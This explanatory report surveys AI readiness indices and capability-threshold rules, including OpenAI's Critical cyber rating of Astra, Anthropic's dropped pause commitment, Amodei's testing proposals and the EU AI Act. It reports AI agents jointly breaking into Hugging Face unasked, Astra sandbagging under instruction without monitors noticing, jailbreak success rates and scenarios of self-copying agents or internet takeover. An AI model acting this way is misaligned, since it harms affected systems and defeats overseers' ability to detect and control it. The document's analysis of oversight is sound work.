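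Governments do this too. The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports ranked countries on how easy their rules made it to run a company. Rush Doshi, Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons found in 2019 that governments had set up special units to raise their rank. India climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Many of the reforms were real, but the Bank assessed India only in Delhi and Mumbai, so a change confined to those two cities could raise the whole country's rank. In 2021 the Bank ended the series after finding irregularities in the data for several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia.

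Nobody seems to have studied AI readiness rankings in the same way, so the evidence about them is indirect. Governments do advertise their results. In *+14 spots in a year* (2025), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation celebrated the country's 40th place and its score of 99.63 percent for digital government services. In *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, Cairo Governorate announced Egypt's 51st place and perfect score for policy capacity.

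Both used figures from December 2025 that Oxford Insights corrected a month later. Ukraine is now 41st, with 80.24 for public sector adoption, although the ministry may have been quoting a narrower score. Egypt is 52nd and kept its perfect 100. The correction moved the Philippines up six places, from 49th to 43rd, almost as many as the seven that Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*, had reported as a year's progress.

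Puerta Pereira notes that the 2024 Oxford Insights index measured a government's "vision" only by whether it had a national AI strategy. A government could therefore raise that score just by publishing one. The OECD's *Digital governments at a turning point* finds that progress is concentrated in strategies and frameworks rather than in consistent use. Rankings do little to discourage that pattern, though they may not have caused it.

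An index also spreads its publisher's idea of maturity. The IMF gives countries higher scores for low tariffs and for wages set by individual firms, though it concedes that centralised bargaining can protect workers and encourage retraining. Salesforce sells AI agents, and its *Global AI Readiness Index* covers 16 markets where the company operates and is meant to help spread the benefits of agents. Oxford Insights also advises governments, so the countries it ranks include potential clients. A poor country that adopts one of these lists as its national plan lets outsiders decide what readiness means. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for the ability of public institutions to contest and revise such imported categories.

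### Is a contestable index better than none?

Rost replies that every composite index contains value judgements, so anyone who builds one should state them openly and show how other weights would change the results. Equal weights barely change the ranking in Rost's own index. Iida and colleagues similarly call their framework normative and try to allow for different approaches, such as voluntary codes instead of laws.

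There is a good practical case for publishing even a flawed index, because without one nobody has figures to dispute a minister's claim that the country is ready. The separate scores are especially useful because they can show officials weaknesses that are not visible in the overall rank. The United Arab Emirates ranks 19th overall but scores only 43.15 for resilience, while Kenya ranks 68th and scores 70.74, more than the Netherlands, which ranks fourth.

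An index that gives false reassurance can be worse than no index. A parliament that sees a perfect score for policy may put off hiring inspectors. Stating the weights doesn't prevent this, because few people who read a headline about a country ranking 51st will look them up. Publishing the separate scores without a total would help more, though it would probably attract less attention.

### What the indices leave out

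No existing index measures societal maturity for AGI. Oxford Insights' resilience pillar is the closest national measure, since it includes preparing for new risks to safety and security. The OECD also scores guardrails, such as oversight bodies and openness about algorithms, but only for governments' own use of AI. It had no 2025 data for the United States, where most of the leading developers are. Company grades cover only the developers.

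Above all, the indices don't specify a level of AI to be ready for, such as the one described in Amodei's essay. A score based on 2023 data can't show whether a government that can supervise chatbots could cope with thousands of agents that find flaws in software. The indices also don't test whether a regulator could stop a dangerous system, whether a court could stop the government from using one against its opponents, or how long hospitals and banks could keep operating if they had to switch off their AI.

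Part of the problem is in relations between countries, which a national score can't measure. All 195 governments could score 100 and still have no way to enforce agreements with one another, one of the weaknesses that worried Bostrom.

A better measure might resemble bank stress tests, in which regulators check whether a bank would survive a specified recession. An assessor could describe a specific failure, such as an AI agent that has copied itself onto computers in four countries, and record how many hours it takes for someone with legal authority to order a shutdown and for someone else to carry it out. Governments would rehearse for this test too, so the assessor should change the scenario each time and not announce it in advance. Rehearsing for many different emergencies would at least be useful practice.

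## Rules that tie capability thresholds to safeguards

Under a conditional rule, if a model can do X, its developer must have safeguard Y in place before going any further. The level of ability that triggers the rule is called a capability threshold. Unlike readiness indices, such a rule specifies what level of AI a government should be ready for, and it can be applied without deciding whether the model is AGI.

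A rule might bar a company from releasing a model that can break into well-protected computers by itself, unless the company can catch customers who use it for crime. Applying this rule requires a measure of the model's capability, such as a trial in which it attacks a set of test computers. It also requires a measure of how well the company catches criminal customers. For example, testers could pose as such customers and count how many of them the company catches within an hour.

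Without the trial, the company can keep claiming that its model is harmless, and a nervous regulator might demand the same precautions for a spelling checker. The fake customers are needed too, because otherwise the company can satisfy the rule by announcing a monitoring team, even one with only two people watching ten million accounts.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A "High" model could make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards even while developing it.

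Under OpenAI's framework, staff write a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on how it might cause severe harm and how well the protections work. A group of company leaders reviews the reports and makes recommendations to top management, which decides. A board committee oversees the decisions.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It had not specified them when it published the framework, but it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

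### Astra's Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which it had not yet released. It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes further delays. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold. This was partly a response to an incident in which agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under a new monitoring system, staff who receive an alert about a likely serious breach are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within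 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity being monitored.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

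The evidence for the rating was good. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it also took control of a computer through a browser that had opened a file. The ability to exploit flaws is easier to judge than general intelligence, because testers can check whether an attack worked.

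It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the rating. OpenAI says the new safety requirements were in place by then, which is roughly what the framework requires. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. Within a month, OpenAI set the new requirements, tested Astra's safeguards and decided they were good enough.

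The published figures don't show whether the safeguards were sufficient. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions), compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If someone tried ten different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, at least one would succeed about 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup>). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, such as classifiers that look for misuse. But OpenAI didn't specify what refusal rate would have been too low for release.

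Greater ability can also weaken a safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor but was harder to monitor. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI had not found Astra doing this on its own initiative in ordinary use. A model that can hide its ability can appear to be below a capability threshold it has already crossed, and monitoring is less useful if the model can evade it.

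Live Science reports that the company has since abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if a model was about to reach a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026.

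Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives as its main reason that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. In the invented race between two companies described earlier, a company that tested while the other rushed also ended up worse off than if both had rushed.

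Anthropic (2026) added, when it announced the change, that the thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available before a longer laboratory study ended. There were also some safeguards that no single company could put in place alone. Security researchers at RAND thought that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

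Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing protections and promised a public report on risks every three to six months. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund argue that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They add that a real pause would have been a believable warning because it is costly, whereas a report that admits high risk and then justifies going ahead is easy to ignore. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra openness, and that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

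They nevertheless came to view the change more favourably, mainly because the risk reports and published goals make Anthropic more open. Losing the pause commitment also worried them less because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the promise had always been conditional: a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. They also point out that the prospect of a costly pause gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's framework similarly lets it reduce safeguards if a less careful rival releases a dangerous model, but OpenAI must announce any reduction and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

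A law that bound every developer could solve the problem of competition, but it would not make the thresholds clearer. In the February version, Anthropic's threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. People could argue indefinitely about whether this meets the threshold, because the estimate's baseline is the previous year rather than 2018–2024, and well-specified tasks are only part of progress.

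One solution is to require safeguards unless the developer can show that its model is below the threshold. OpenAI took this approach with Astra in August, and Anthropic took it with its models' knowledge of biology. Some harmless models would get expensive safeguards, but developers would gain nothing by leaving a test inconclusive.

### Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed a law to make such testing compulsory in the United States. He had previously favoured laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices, because rules written too early might miss the real dangers. By June he thought the dangers were clear enough. He modelled the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

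The proposal would require independent testing of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government licenses and inspects. If they found unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei would confine this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism.

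Unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, the proposal would give the decision to someone other than the developer. But aviation inspectors can draw on decades of accidents and well-understood physics, while AI testers have few accidents to learn from and tests whose results are often unclear. Private testers might also be lenient if the companies they test can choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities whose issuers paid for the ratings. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning testers and setting their fees.

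Congress has not passed a law that ties capability thresholds to safeguards. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation had largely stalled, but that this might change when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

### Pacing the frontier

By September Amodei no longer thought testing was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called for slower progress because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because many agents in the Hugging Face incident had cooperated in an attack that nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

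Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access like that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

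Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, outlined a law based on five principles. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises them:

- Companies assess risks before they start training a leading model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers check the models, and the authorities can block dangerous ones.
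- Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
- Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- The authorities can block training or release if a model reaches a set level of ability without matching safeguards.

Anthropic also chose to delay the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research can go ahead during the wait.

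If a company trained a new leading model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of capabilities research about 16 percent of the time. A 60-day wait would keep it out two-thirds of the time, and a 90-day wait would last until the next model replaced it. The company could still use the previous model, so even a 90-day wait would slow self-improvement rather than stop it.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That reason is about how much ground Anthropic might lose to its competitors. The world probably gains much less than six weeks of extra time, because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay and its competitors aren't waiting. A slowdown across the industry should be far more effective.

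Outsiders also can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. Anthropic's October filing for investors had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. This is some evidence that the delay is real, because false statements in such a filing carry legal risk, but it also means the November announcement was partly old news.

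Evaluators inside the company could check the schedule if they had enough access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the idea but reports that companies have given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to follow only the letter of the law.

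### The EU's computing threshold

The European Union's AI Act already binds developers, though it doesn't use the term AGI. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and could therefore cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. This standard rises as the most advanced models improve, so legislators didn't have to choose a fixed level of intelligence.

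The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed the Turing test, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

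6 × (4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>

That is nearly four times the threshold. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same text would fall below it, at about 6.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

A developer can estimate the computing needed to train a model before training starts, and can't lower it by having the model underperform on a test. But computing is only a rough guide to danger. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model as capable as LLaMa would fall below the EU AI Act's threshold within two years. To allow for such errors, the Act lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as benchmark results and numbers of users. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk.

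Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to meet European requirements, lists loss of control among these risks and defines it as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

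These powers are stronger than anything in a company's own framework but weaker than Amodei's proposal. A developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the Commission may have to act after the danger has appeared. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, the stage at which OpenAI's rules for Critical models first apply.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

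The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, goes much further. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, were among the first to sign.

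This rule is also conditional, but its conditions concern scientists and the public rather than a company's safeguards. Requiring both makes sense because scientists can estimate a risk but have no special authority to accept it for everyone else.

A survey could measure scientific consensus, but its organisers would have to decide who counts as an expert. Many of the people who know most about leading models work for the companies that want to build superintelligence, but excluding them would lose much of that knowledge. The organisers would also need to define "safe" numerically. If 90 percent of experts called a design safe but typically gave it a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll would be about 160 million people. It would be better for the organisers to ask for probabilities and publish the experts' reasons for them.

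Public support is easier to poll, but the results depend on the question asked. In the institute's poll of American adults, 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who might one day support superintelligence with people who never would. It also covers only one country, but superintelligence would affect every country, including those where people can't safely disagree with the government. A vote in an elected parliament would be slower than a poll but would make somebody accountable for the decision.

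As some critics point out, nobody can fully show that superintelligence is safe without building it, but researchers could still test methods of control on weaker systems and see whether they keep working as the systems improve. If the methods failed on models like Astra, researchers would have little reason to trust them on far more capable ones. Success would be less conclusive, because a superintelligence might get round controls that weaker models could not.

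Amodei's argument against stopping, that authoritarian states would carry on, also applies here. It is a serious objection to a ban in one country, but a weaker one to a verifiable global ban. Because a global ban would cover development, inspectors would have to act before anyone built a superintelligent system, so the capability threshold would need to be well below superintelligence. They would probably have to use a limit on computing power, which would have the same weaknesses as the EU's limit.

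The statement doesn't specify how much agreement would be enough to lift the ban. Without a threshold, opponents could always ask for more consensus, and a government that wanted to go ahead could declare it had enough. Specifying the survey, the voters and the required majorities before anyone knew the results would make both harder.
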